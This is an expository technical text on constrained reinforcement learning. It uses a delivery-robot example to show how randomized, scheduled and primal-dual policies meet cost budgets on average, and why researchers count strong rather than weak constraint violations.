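If episodes cost too much, the budget can be lowered, but for the delivery robot with two routes this only makes the costly shortcut less frequent. Lowering the budget from 6 to 5 reduces the probability of taking the shortcut from 0.6 to 0.5 and the expected reward from 7.6 to 7. The shortcut still costs 10, so half the deliveries now cost twice the budget. With a budget of 1, one delivery in ten would cost ten times the budget.

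A route of intermediate cost can improve the result. With the canal path, which earns 8 and costs 5, the best policy under a budget of 6 takes the shortcut 20% of the time. Under a budget of 5, the robot always takes the canal path and no delivery exceeds the budget. Under a budget of 4, it takes the canal path 80% of the time and the cautious route otherwise, so 80% of deliveries exceed the budget, though only by 1. A tighter budget can therefore make violations more frequent but each one smaller.

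A designer might also set the training budget below the real limit to leave a margin. How much this helps depends on the policy. If the ten-step agent tosses a coin at every step, lowering its average cost from 5 to 4 reduces the share of episodes that cost more than 5 from 37.7% to 16.6%. Lowering the average to 2 reduces that share to 0.6%, but the agent then earns only 2 of a possible 5. If the agent instead chooses at random, once per episode, between always working and never working, an average cost of 2 still leaves 20% of episodes at a cost of 10. The alternating agent stays within 5 without any margin.

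### Before and after the coin lands

A randomized policy that meets its limit before the coin toss can break it once the result is known. If the ten-step agent's coin lands on "always work", the episode will cost 10 against a budget of 5. If it lands on "never work", the agent will use none of the budget. An agent that then solved the problem again with the full budget would toss the coin a second time. Allowing one such repeat makes it work in 75% of episodes and raises the expected cost to 7.5. The limit therefore holds on average only if the agent accepts the first result, even when a new toss looks better.

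Chance in the environment can cause the same conflict. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyze an example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). A system starts in state x and is equally likely to move to state y or to a set of states that it can never leave. In that set, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In state y, it can choose action a, which earns $10 per step, or action b, which earns $20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

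Action b breaks the limit from x, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%, so the system must plan to take a. But a system that started in y could take b, since 10% is within the limit. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which a plan that is optimal from the start remains optimal for the same problem at every state the system reaches.

Chong and colleagues show that a version of the principle survives if the limit changes along the way. The risk of ending up in the place other than y uses up part of the 12.5%, which leaves a limit of 5% for a system that reaches y, and action a is best under that limit. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because a system in y has already avoided the other place. They take from Shapiro the requirement of time consistency, which is that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

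The adjustment can also work in the opposite direction, with a stranger result. In another of their examples, a person has a tiny chance of winning a lottery and should expect to be broke no more than 30% of the time. A person who doesn't win and lives modestly is broke 20% of the time, so almost everyone leaves a third of the allowance unused. Averaging lets the rare winner use all of it. Chong and colleagues calculate that if the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is for a winner to squander the money, since even a winner who was always broke would not bring the average above 30%.

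Whether the view from the start is reasonable depends on who is harmed. If Haviv's system is one of 1,000 factories and the bad states release pollution into a shared lake, about 500 factories will pollute 20% of the time. The others, which reach y, must then stay at or below 5% to keep the average at 12.5%, so it makes sense for them to choose a. If each factory pollutes its own pond, the factories that reach y gain nothing by compensating for the rest, and b keeps them within the limit.

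### Limits on a single long run

Haviv recommended a sample-path constraint, which requires the average cost along the actual run to stay within the limit with probability one. A policy that meets this constraint from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, so winners of the lottery can no longer squander their money. However, Chong and colleagues point out that no policy meets such a constraint in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end in a part of the system where 20% of the time is spent in bad states, whatever the system does in y. They propose imposing limits only on the parts of the system that a decision can still affect, which allows the system to choose b in y.

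Sample-path constraints go back to *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989), which compared them with limits on expected average cost. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent for some classes of problem, but in many others they allow different policies and have different optimal ones.

In a small example, an agent starts in a workshop, where every step earns 1 and costs 1. At any step it can leave for a yard, where reward and cost are both 0, but it cannot return. Its long-run average cost may be at most 0.5. If it leaves with the same positive probability at every step, it will eventually leave, so its long-run average reward and cost are 0. If it never leaves, its average cost is 1, which exceeds the limit. So no stationary policy, meaning one whose probabilities never change over time, meets the limit with a positive average reward. But an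 agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to leave at once or stay forever has an expected average reward and cost of 0.5.

Under a limit on expected cost, this toss is the best plan, even though half of the runs have twice the permitted cost at every step. A sample-path constraint rules out the toss. The agent has to leave eventually, and the stationary policy of leaving at once does as well as any other. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), Ross and Varadarajan prove more generally that in a finite problem, if any policy meets the sample-path constraint, then stationary policies that meet it can come arbitrarily close to optimal.

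Their 1989 paper covers communicating problems, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent could return from the yard, it could toss a coin at every step, leaving and coming back with equal probabilities, and spend half its time in each place along almost every run. A single toss at the start could not achieve this.

Stationary policies can perform much worse than a lottery. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) studies agents that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. In one of its examples, the best time-dependent policy reaches the target with a probability almost 1 higher than any stationary policy does. Its algorithm solves the linear program and then builds a policy around a lottery, adapting a construction by Krass and Vrieze. Their *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain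 Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* matches any achievable set of long-run frequencies by switching from one stationary policy to another at a random time. These methods recover the full expected reward, but they use the kind of lottery that a sample-path constraint may forbid.

*Markov control processes with pathwise constraints* (2010) later extended sample-path constraints to general state spaces and unbounded rewards. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) covers agents that don't know the environment's probabilities in advance.

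These constraints limit a long-run average, so a single episode can still cost any amount. If the ten-step agent repeats its episodes forever, tossing the coin before every episode satisfies the constraint, because the average cost per episode converges to 5 with probability one. The constraint rules out tossing the coin only once, at deployment, but still lets half of all episodes cost 10. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* gives a rate for problems that are roughly communicating. Under every policy, the probability that the state-action frequencies along a run lie more than a given distance outside a certain region with flat sides falls exponentially with time. Each point of that region is the long-run limit under some policy, and one of them corresponds to always working. The theorem therefore bounds how likely the frequencies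 are to be far outside the region after a long run, but it doesn't keep the agent within its budget.

### Schedules instead of coins

An agent that only has to meet a limit on its long-run average cost can often follow a schedule instead of tossing a coin. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross showed that a round-robin policy, which alternates between actions in a fixed order, is optimal for finite problems with one cost limit in which every deterministic policy settles into a single set of recurring states. The delivery robot with a budget of 6 could take the shortcut on the first three of every five deliveries. Its average cost would then be exactly 6 after every fifth delivery. With a coin, the average after 100 deliveries would typically be off by about 0.5.

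For the robot with a budget of 5, ten deliveries on alternating routes cost exactly 50. If the robot instead picks each route with a fair coin, ten deliveries cost more than 50 in 37.7% of cases, for the same reason as in the ten-step example. A depot that pays for electricity by the week would prefer the alternating schedule, but a pedestrian on the shortcut is no safer under it, since each delivery there still costs 10.

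A fixed schedule can also coincide with a pattern that the model leaves out. If the robot takes the shortcut on alternate days and those happen to be market days, its true average cost is higher than the model predicts, as when the ten-step agent worked at the expensive odd steps. Tossing a coin independently of the calendar avoids this. Ross's result avoids the problem only because his model's states include everything that affects the cost.

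Ross also conjectured that a steering policy is optimal. This kind of policy chooses whichever option moves the average so far towards the limit, so it needs hardly more storage than a deterministic policy. If the ten-step agent started with work and then worked whenever its average cost per step was at or below 0.5, it would alternate without a timetable. *Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026) applies steering to a system that sends updates to a remote receiver under a limit on its transmission rate. It finds two policies with rates on either side of the limit, and after each cycle the system switches between them according to its rate so far.

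Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, explain why such different methods can have the same long-run cost. For each state, they track the share of visits on which the agent takes each action. If every stationary policy settles into a single set of recurring states, the limits of these shares determine the average cost, whether the agent reaches them by tossing a coin, following a schedule or adjusting its rule as it learns. With infinitely many states, the agent must also not drift off forever. In their counterexample, a process moves to a new state at every step and incurs a cost of 1 each time, so the average cost is 1 even though the long-run frequency of every state is zero.

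*Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* (1993) proposed a class of policies that change over time and showed that it always contains an optimal one for criteria of this kind. The policies can change over time because the criterion depends only on the limit. An agent that works for its first million steps and then alternates between work and rest has the same long-run average cost as one that alternates from the start.

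## How primal-dual training meets the limit only on average

A delivery robot that follows a fixed schedule of routes can keep its average cost at exactly 6, even though each delivery costs either 10 or 0. Primal-dual training often produces the same pattern across rounds. Each round improves the policy under the current penalty per unit of cost, then raises the penalty if the policy exceeded the cost limit or lowers it if the policy stayed under. On many problems the policies never converge, and the standard guarantee covers only their average.

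### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian of a constrained Markov decision process combines reward and cost in one number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

Here R(π) and C(π) are the expected reward and cost of policy π, b is the budget, and λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. L falls by λ for each unit of expected cost over the budget and rises by λ for each unit under it. With λ fixed, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximizing L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc.

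The dual function d(λ) is the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies π, for a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0. If a policy meets the limit, then C(π) ≤ b, so L(π, λ) is at least R(π). Therefore d(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of every policy that meets the limit, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

For the robot with two routes, the cautious route scores 4 + 6λ and the shortcut scores 10 − 4λ. Any random choice between them scores a weighted average, so d(λ) is the larger of the two. The shortcut scores higher until the two are equal at λ = 0.6, and the cautious route scores higher after that, so d(λ) falls and then rises. The lowest bound is 7.6, which equals the reward of the best policy within the limit.

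*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two numbers agree, a property called strong duality, if rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget. The second requirement is called Slater's condition, and the robot satisfies it because the cautious route costs 0.

Their proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the budget b. For the robot, this is 4 + 0.6b up to a budget of 10, and 10 above that. The function is concave because averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third, whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. A standard theorem of convex analysis then rules out a gap between the two numbers. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this function at the actual budget. For the robot it is 0.6, the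 extra reward from one more unit of budget.

Strong duality depends on randomized policies. If the robot may not randomize, its best reward is 4 for every budget below 10 and 10 once the budget reaches 10. At a budget of 6, the lowest dual bound is still 7.6, which leaves a gap of 3.6. Neural networks can also leave a gap, because they can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap for networks that can approximate any stochastic policy. If the closest network's action probabilities differ from the target's by at most ε in total in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They concede that many networks used in practice don't qualify, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

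Slater's condition also keeps the optimal price finite. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this price is at most (R* − R(π̄))/ξ, where R* is the best reward within the budget and π̄ is a policy that stays below the budget by a margin ξ. For the robot, taking the always-cautious policy as π̄, the bound is (7.6 − 4)/6 = 0.6, which equals the optimal price. If even the safest policy comes close to the budget, ξ is small and the bound is large.

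### What the right price leaves open

At a multiplier of 0.6, both routes and every mix of them score 7.6, so they tie, as they do with the single reward r − λ*c. Solving the dual problem therefore gives the best policy's reward without identifying that policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so if only one policy maximizes it, that policy solves the constrained problem. They expect ties to be common, because whenever the constrained problem needs a randomized policy, some deterministic policy also maximizes the Lagrangian.

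The right policy must also leave the multiplier unchanged, which for the robot means an expected cost of exactly 6. In *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) state this condition as complementary slackness, meaning the multiplier times the unused budget is zero. A method that only maximizes the total of r − λc does not enforce it.

### Five rounds by hand

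The simplest version of the algorithm finds the best policy at the current price, measures its expected cost C, and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − b)),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, the robot's price rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 after a round with the shortcut and falls by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 after a round with the cautious route. Starting from 0.35, training goes as follows.

| Round | Price | Cautious scores | Shortcut scores | Policy | Expected cost | Next price |
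|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 6.1 | 8.6 | shortcut | 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 7.3 | 7.8 | shortcut | 10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 7.0 | cautious | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 6.7 | 8.2 | shortcut | 10 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.9 | 7.4 | cautious | 0 | 0.35 |

After round 5 the Lagrange multiplier returns to 0.35 and the cycle repeats. Over the five rounds, the average cost is 30/5 = 6 and the average reward is 38/5 = 7.6, the same as for the best policy. But three of the five policies cost 10 each, and the other two earn only 4 each.

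More training repeats the cycle. Testing all the policies and keeping the best one within the limit doesn't help, because that is always the cautious route. Reaching the optimal Lagrange multiplier exactly doesn't help either. If the multiplier starts at 0, three rounds of shortcuts raise it to 0.6, where the routes tie. If the robot then takes the shortcut, the multiplier goes to 0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and back to 0.6, which is another cycle with three shortcuts in five rounds.

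A smaller step size η brings the Lagrange multiplier closer to 0.6, but each round's policy still either always takes the shortcut or always takes the cautious route. Once the multiplier is near 0.6, it stays between 0.6 − 6η and 0.6 + 4η. With η = 0.001, this range is 0.594 to 0.604, where the dual function is at most 0.024 above its minimum of 7.6.

Paternain and colleagues analyze a primal-dual algorithm and state that it converges to the optimal solution, but their theorem bounds the dual function at the final multiplier, not the cost of the final policy. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. They plot the duality gap, which practically vanishes when the algorithm finds the exact best policy for each multiplier. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in *State Augmented Constrained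 Reinforcement Learning* that dual methods do not in general converge to optimal policies, and that one cannot stop the iteration at some round and claim that the policy from that round is close to optimal.

### Proof that the average cost meets the budget

The price goes up when a policy overspends and down when one underspends, so it works like a running account of the total overspending. Write C_t for the expected cost of the policy in round t and λ_t for the price in that round, counting from t = 0. Since max(0, x) is never less than x, the update gives

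λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t + η(C_t − b).

Adding up these inequalities over T rounds gives λ_T ≥ λ_0 + η Σ(C_t − b). Because λ_0 is not negative, dividing by ηT yields

(1/T) Σ (C_t − b) ≤ λ_T/(ηT).

The left side is the average violation. If the price stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero as T grows.

Slater's condition keeps the multiplier λ bounded. The safe policy π̄, which has margin ξ, scores at least R(π̄) + λξ, while any policy over budget is penalized and scores less than the highest possible reward R_max. Once λ passes (R_max − R(π̄))/ξ, the safe policy therefore beats every policy over budget, so the best policy must be within budget and λ cannot rise further. For the robot, this threshold is (10 − 4)/6 = 1, and one last step from just below it can add at most 0.2, so λ never exceeds 1.2. The average violation after 1,000 rounds is therefore at most 1.2/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.024.

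Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the same recursion for an agent that measures its costs from sampled runs. They show that the multiplier doesn't grow without bound, as it would if the average cost stayed above the limit.

### The matching argument for reward

The policy in round t maximizes the Lagrangian at price λ_t, so its score is d(λ_t), which is at least the best reward within the budget, R*. This means that

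R_t ≥ R* + λ_t(C_t − b),

where R_t is the policy's expected reward. A policy that exceeds the budget must therefore earn more than R*, by at least the price of its excess. A policy that stays under the budget may earn less than R*, by at most the price of what it leaves unused.

It remains to show that these shortfalls are small on average. Squaring the price update gives

λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2ηλ_t(C_t − b) + η²(C_t − b)².

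Let B be the largest possible value of |C_t − b|. Summing over T rounds, and using the fact that λ_T² cannot be negative, shows that the average of λ_t(C_t − b) is at least −λ_0²/(2ηT) − ηB²/2. The average reward is therefore at least

R* − λ_0²/(2ηT) − ηB²/2.

The first error term shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the second depends only on the step size. For the robot, B is 6, so with η = 0.05 the second term is 0.9 and the proof guarantees an average reward of at least about 6.7 in the long run. The actual average is 7.6, so the bound is loose here.

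A larger step size η reduces the bound on the average violation, which is proportional to 1/(ηT), but increases the lasting loss of reward, which is proportional to η. Choosing η proportional to 1/√T makes both errors shrink like 1/√T, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. Chen and colleagues consider a faster rate unlikely for methods of this type. They prove a rate of log(T)/√T with a step size that shrinks over time, even though their algorithm makes only one policy update per round. Earlier algorithms had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time the Lagrange multiplier changed.

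### What the theorem covers

The guarantee applies to one policy, the mixture of all T trained policies with equal probabilities, whose expected reward and cost are the averages of the R_t and the C_t. The first theorem of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) states both the reward bound and the constraint bound for this mixture.

The theorem doesn't bound the cost of any individual policy, including the last one. It also doesn't guarantee that any policy in the run is both nearly optimal and nearly within the budget, and the five-round cycle contains no such policy. In the average violation, often called weak violation, a round under the budget can cancel out a round over it.

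The phrase "zero constraint violation" can refer to the same average. Ding and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter constraint removes the remaining average violation, at a small loss of reward. If the robot trains with a budget of 5, the Lagrange multiplier rises and falls by the same amount, and after the first few rounds the robot alternates between the two routes. The average cost is then below the limit of 6, but every second policy still has a cost of 10.

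The average can start at any round, because the inequality for the price holds from any round onward. The robot's last 100 rounds therefore have an average violation of at most (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.05 × 100) = 0.1, given that its price stays between 0.3 and 0.8. Starting later leaves out the early, poorly trained policies, but it is harder to justify for algorithms that adjust the policy only a little in each round. The bound of Ding and colleagues includes a term for the distance between the starting policy and the optimal one, which they keep small by starting from a policy that gives every action the same probability. A policy from the middle of training may almost never take an action that the optimal policy needs, which makes this term large.

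### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

The standard algorithm with a proven convergence rate is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues. With finitely many states and actions, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The advantage is how much better the action scores than the policy's average in that state, under the current Lagrange multiplier. The method updates the multiplier as before, but keeps it within a fixed interval.

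With rewards and constraint values between 0 and 1 per step, the average shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average violation is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T). Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. The bounds that Ding and colleagues prove for a simpler policy gradient method do, and they shrink only like 1/T^(1/4). The constants are large, so with γ = 0.9, where total rewards can reach 10, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 1 only after 490,000 rounds. The bounds are worst-case and assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly.

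The proof for the average constraint violation has to change because the Lagrange multiplier has an upper limit U, and once it reaches U it stops growing with further violations. Ding and colleagues instead compare the multipliers used in training with a fixed multiplier λ. They show that, for every λ between 0 and U, the average shortfall in reward plus λ times the average violation is at most a small number δ. They then set λ to U if the average violation is positive, and to zero otherwise.

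Overspending policies can earn more than R*, so the shortfall may be negative and offset part of the violation. By strong duality, a policy over budget by v earns at most λ*v more than R*, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. For the robot, overspending by 1 adds at most 0.6 to the reward. If the upper limit U on the multiplier is at least 2λ*, the violation can therefore be at most 2δ/U.

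This last step needs a single policy whose reward and cost equal the averages over all rounds. Ding and colleagues note that such a policy exists because occupancy measures can be averaged, but the algorithm never constructs it. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which covers agents that cannot see the full state, chooses the fixed Lagrange multiplier in the same way and again bounds the average violation.

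This method changes its policies gradually, so they don't have to jump between the two routes as in the five-round cycle. In the robot's problem, they still don't settle. When the price is below 0.6, the probability of the shortcut rises, and when that probability is above 0.6, the price rises. With extremely small steps, the price and probability circle the solution, where both are 0.6, without getting closer. With steps of ordinary size, they move farther from it each round until the price reaches an end of its interval. Lu and colleagues ran the method on a problem with a single decision between two actions, like the robot's, and its policies oscillated.

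Gradual updates can also prolong each violation. In an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a policy trained by a primal-dual method took about 8,000 rounds to switch its behavior after the Lagrange multiplier had passed the switching point. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so the violations were longer and larger than when the agent switched policies immediately.

Ding and colleagues prove that every policy update improves the sum of reward and constraint performance, with the constraint weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier, but either one alone may get worse. Chen and colleagues state that primal-dual methods of this type need averaging to converge, because in some examples the policies from individual rounds do not. Later regularized and damped variants change the problem or the updates so that the policies themselves converge.

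### Storing and averaging policies

To use the mixture, an operator has to store the policy from every round it covers. The robot's rounds repeat the same two policies, so it needs to store only those two and their proportions. When the policy is a neural network, every round produces slightly different weights. A network with 1 million weights takes about 4 megabytes, so 1,000 rounds take 4 gigabytes, which is manageable. For a network with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 rounds take 14 terabytes.

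The theory may require far more rounds than that. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* gives a formula for a number of rounds sufficient to reach a given error. With a discount factor of 0.9, an optimal Lagrange multiplier of 1, an upper limit of 2 on the multiplier and a target error of 0.1, the formula gives 320,000 rounds.

Averaging the networks' weights would save the storage, but it produces a different policy. Suppose the robot's network has a single weight θ, and the robot takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Five rounds of training give θ = 5, 5, −5, 5 and −5, so the robot takes the shortcut about 99% of the time in three rounds and about 1% in the other two. The mixture of all five has an expected cost of 5.99. The average weight is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and an expected cost of 7.3. If the weights were 10 and −10 instead of 5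 and −5, the average weight would be 2 and its expected cost would be 8.8.

Averaging the action probabilities works for the robot, which makes only one decision, but can fail when there are several. Suppose a robot first decides whether to go through a yard with a gate and, if it does, then decides whether to wait at the gate or force it open, at a cost of 10. One policy always goes through the yard and always waits. Another never enters the yard, so its choice at the gate is untrained and happens to be to force it open. Neither policy ever incurs the cost, and neither does a mixture of them. A policy that averages their action probabilities enters the yard half the time and forces the gate half of those times, for an expected cost of 2.5.

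Chen and colleagues avoid this error by averaging occupancy measures. They obtain a single stochastic policy by weighting each policy's action probabilities in a state by how often that policy visits the state:

π̃(a | s) = Σ_t x_t(s) π_t(a | s) / Σ_t x_t(s),

where x_t(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the policy from round t. In the gate example, the policy that never enters the yard gets zero weight there, so the combined policy always waits. In a problem with a few thousand states, this solves the storage problem. With camera images or sensor readings as states, the agent almost never sees the same state twice, so nobody can tabulate the visits.

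A designer could instead train one network to imitate the actions that the mixture takes in sample episodes. This approximates the same formula, but the imitation adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that storing the whole sequence of weights is impractical and that finding a compact substitute is difficult. They suggest including the Lagrange multiplier in the agent's state and continuing to update it while the agent operates.

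### The case for the mixture

The mixture is still a legitimate policy for the problem as stated. Chen and colleagues include mixtures in the set of allowed policies and count the initial draw in the expected cost. The constraint limits the expected cost, and the mixture meets it up to a small error. The definition of a constrained Markov decision process does not require each policy in the mixture to meet the limit.

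If the robot draws one of the five policies in its cycle before every delivery, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.6, just as the best stochastic policy does. Both have the same chance of a costly delivery, so anyone who objects to the mixture because it is random would also have to object to the best stochastic policy. Their episode costs match exactly only because each delivery has a single decision.

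Meeting a limit on average is also enough for some uses. Chen and colleagues apply their algorithm to inventory planning and to routing customers to servers. In the routing problem, a pool of servers has a fixed capacity that no schedule can exceed at any moment. They relax this to a limit on expected use, because the relaxed problem splits into small parts that are much easier to solve, and then modify the resulting policy so that it stays within the true capacity. In their simulations, the modified policy performs as well as or better than leading heuristics.

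The defense holds only if operators draw a policy from the mixture for each episode, in the proportions that training produced, and run whichever one is drawn. Ordinary engineering practice can easily break these conditions. If an engineer tests the robot's five policies and discards the two cautious ones because they earn a reward of only 4, the remaining mixture has an expected cost of 10. If the engineer instead discards the three that exceed the budget, the remaining mixture earns a reward of 4.

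## Counting violations so that safe and unsafe episodes cannot cancel

The delivery robot's five rounds of training produce policies with expected costs of 10, 10, 0, 10 and 0, which average to the budget of 6. If the robot learns on real streets, it makes a real delivery with each of these policies. Researchers who study this kind of learning therefore often use a stricter total, in which a round below the budget cannot offset a round above it.

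### Weak and strong violation

Let C_t be the expected cost of the policy in round t and b the budget. After T rounds,

weak violation = Σ (C_t − b),

strong violation = Σ max(0, C_t − b).

If there are several budgets, papers compute the sum for each one and report the largest.

Over one cycle of the robot's training, the weak violation is 4 + 4 − 6 + 4 − 6 = 0 and the strong violation is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. As the cycle repeats, the weak violation never exceeds 8, its value after two rounds, while the strong violation grows by 12 every cycle, or 2.4 per round.

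Gains and shortfalls in reward can cancel in the same way. Regret is the total shortfall in expected reward compared with the best policy within the budget, which earns 7.6. The shortcut earns 2.4 more than that and the cautious route 3.6 less, so the regret over a cycle is −2.4 − 2.4 + 3.6 − 2.4 + 3.6 = 0. Strong regret includes only the shortfalls, so it is 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 per cycle.

Theorists look for bounds on total violation that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average violation per round then shrinks to zero. But the robot's average strong violation stays at 2.4 however long it trains.

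*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investor with a budget of 0.5 and three options, which cost 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The middle option earns the average of the other two. An investor who alternates between the most and least expensive options earns as much in total as one who always picks the middle option, and both have a weak violation of zero. But the alternating investor goes 0.4 into debt every second time.

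They also argue that a vehicle that crashes into a wall cannot make up for it by driving overly safely in the next episode. But if the cost counts crashes, the expected number of crashes over T rounds is Tb plus the weak violation, so an operator who cares only about the total needs only the weak measure. The strong measure matters more if different people bear the risk in different rounds, or if harm starts above a threshold. Zuo, Wang and He (*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, 2026) mention automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm.

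The case for strong regret is weaker, since few people object to extra reward. Müller and colleagues consider applying the strong measure only to violations, but they defend using it for regret as well with a payment scheme in which the agent receives no more than a policy within the limits could earn. The robot would then receive 7.6 for each shortcut and 4 for each cautious delivery, or 6.16 on average.

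### Why linear programs have strong bounds

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to this problem, which they called "error cancellations", in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They analyzed four algorithms for an agent that does not know its environment. In each episode, the agent estimates costs and transition probabilities from its experience, then adjusts the estimates optimistically, most of all for actions it has rarely tried. With high probability, the best policy then still appears to be within the budget, and the agent has a reason to try unfamiliar actions.

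Two of the algorithms solve a linear program over occupancy measures in every episode, and their strong violation is at most of order √T. The other two use Lagrange multipliers, and their √T bounds cover only weak violation. Efroni and colleagues believed that this difference came from the methods themselves, not from a weakness in their proofs.

An inequality in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) helps to explain the difference. If Ĉ_t is the agent's estimate of the cost of its policy in round t, then

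strong violation ≤ Σ max(0, C_t − Ĉ_t) + Σ max(0, Ĉ_t − b).

The terms C_t − Ĉ_t are estimation errors, which shrink roughly like 1/√n after n observations and add up to order √T. The terms Ĉ_t − b are the amounts by which the estimated cost exceeds the budget. A linear program only returns policies whose estimated cost is within the budget, so these terms are never positive. A Lagrangian method does not enforce the budget in any single round, so its policies can keep swinging from one side of the budget to the other. The excesses can then add up in proportion to T even if every estimate is perfect, as they do in the robot's cycle.

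The drawback of linear programs is their size. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the program for OptCMDP, one of the two algorithms, has about 500 million variables. Another version needs only about 500,000, but has a worse constant in its bound. The agent has to solve the program again in every episode. Efroni and colleagues left open whether Lagrangian methods, which need much less computation, could also have strong bounds.

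### A price that rises with the excess

A partial answer came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses the augmented Lagrangian, under which each additional unit of cost has a higher price than the one before. In each round, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

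R(π) − (1/2η) · max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b))²,

where R(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected reward and cost, λ is the Lagrange multiplier and η the step size. It then updates λ in the usual way.

Suppose the robot knows its routes and starts, as in the five-round cycle, with λ = 0.35 and η = 0.05. The penalty for one more unit of cost is now λ + η(C − b), and the robot raises its probability of taking the shortcut until this penalty reaches 0.6, where the two routes tie. In round 1, the penalty is only 0.55 even at probability 1, so the robot always takes the shortcut, at a cost of 10. In round 2, λ is 0.55 and the penalty reaches 0.6 at probability 0.7, for an expected cost of 7. This raises λ to 0.6, and from round 3 on the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.6. Its strong violation stays at 5 from then on, with 4 from round 1 and 1 from round 2.

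For an agent that has to learn its environment, Müller and colleagues prove bounds of order √T on both strong regret and strong violation. But their algorithm needs a lot of computation. The penalty squares a quantity that depends on the whole episode, so the agent cannot treat it as a reward collected step by step. Instead, the algorithm has to solve a series of ordinary Markov decision processes in every round to find a good policy. In a 2024 paper with Volkan Cevher, the same four researchers wrote that the algorithm lacks the desired computational efficiency.

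OptAug-CMDP also requires a known policy that stays strictly below the budget, and the margin by which it does so. The agent repeats this policy for several episodes before it starts to explore. Halving the margin can quadruple the number of episodes that the theorem requires. Müller and colleagues consider the assumption realistic in many settings, such as car racing, where the known policy must keep the car on the track but may drive arbitrarily slowly.

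### From a bound to a count of episodes

Müller and colleagues' 2024 algorithm is a primal-dual method that takes about as much computation per round as the standard one. It adds regularization terms that damp the swings, and it does not need to be given a safe policy. Its strong regret and strong violation are at most of order T^(13/14). The bound on the average violation therefore shrinks like T^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2^14 = 16,384 times as many rounds.

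A strong bound also limits the number of rounds whose policy exceeds the budget by ε or more. Each such round adds at least ε to the strong violation, so if the strong violation is at most V, there are at most V/ε of them. A weak bound doesn't limit this number. The robot's weak violation is zero at the end of every cycle, even though 60% of its rounds exceed the budget by 4.

If training lasts 10,000 rounds and we ignore constants, a √T bound limits the strong violation to 100, so at most 25 rounds can exceed the budget by 4 or more. A T^0.93 bound allows a strong violation of about 5,200, or about 1,300 such rounds.

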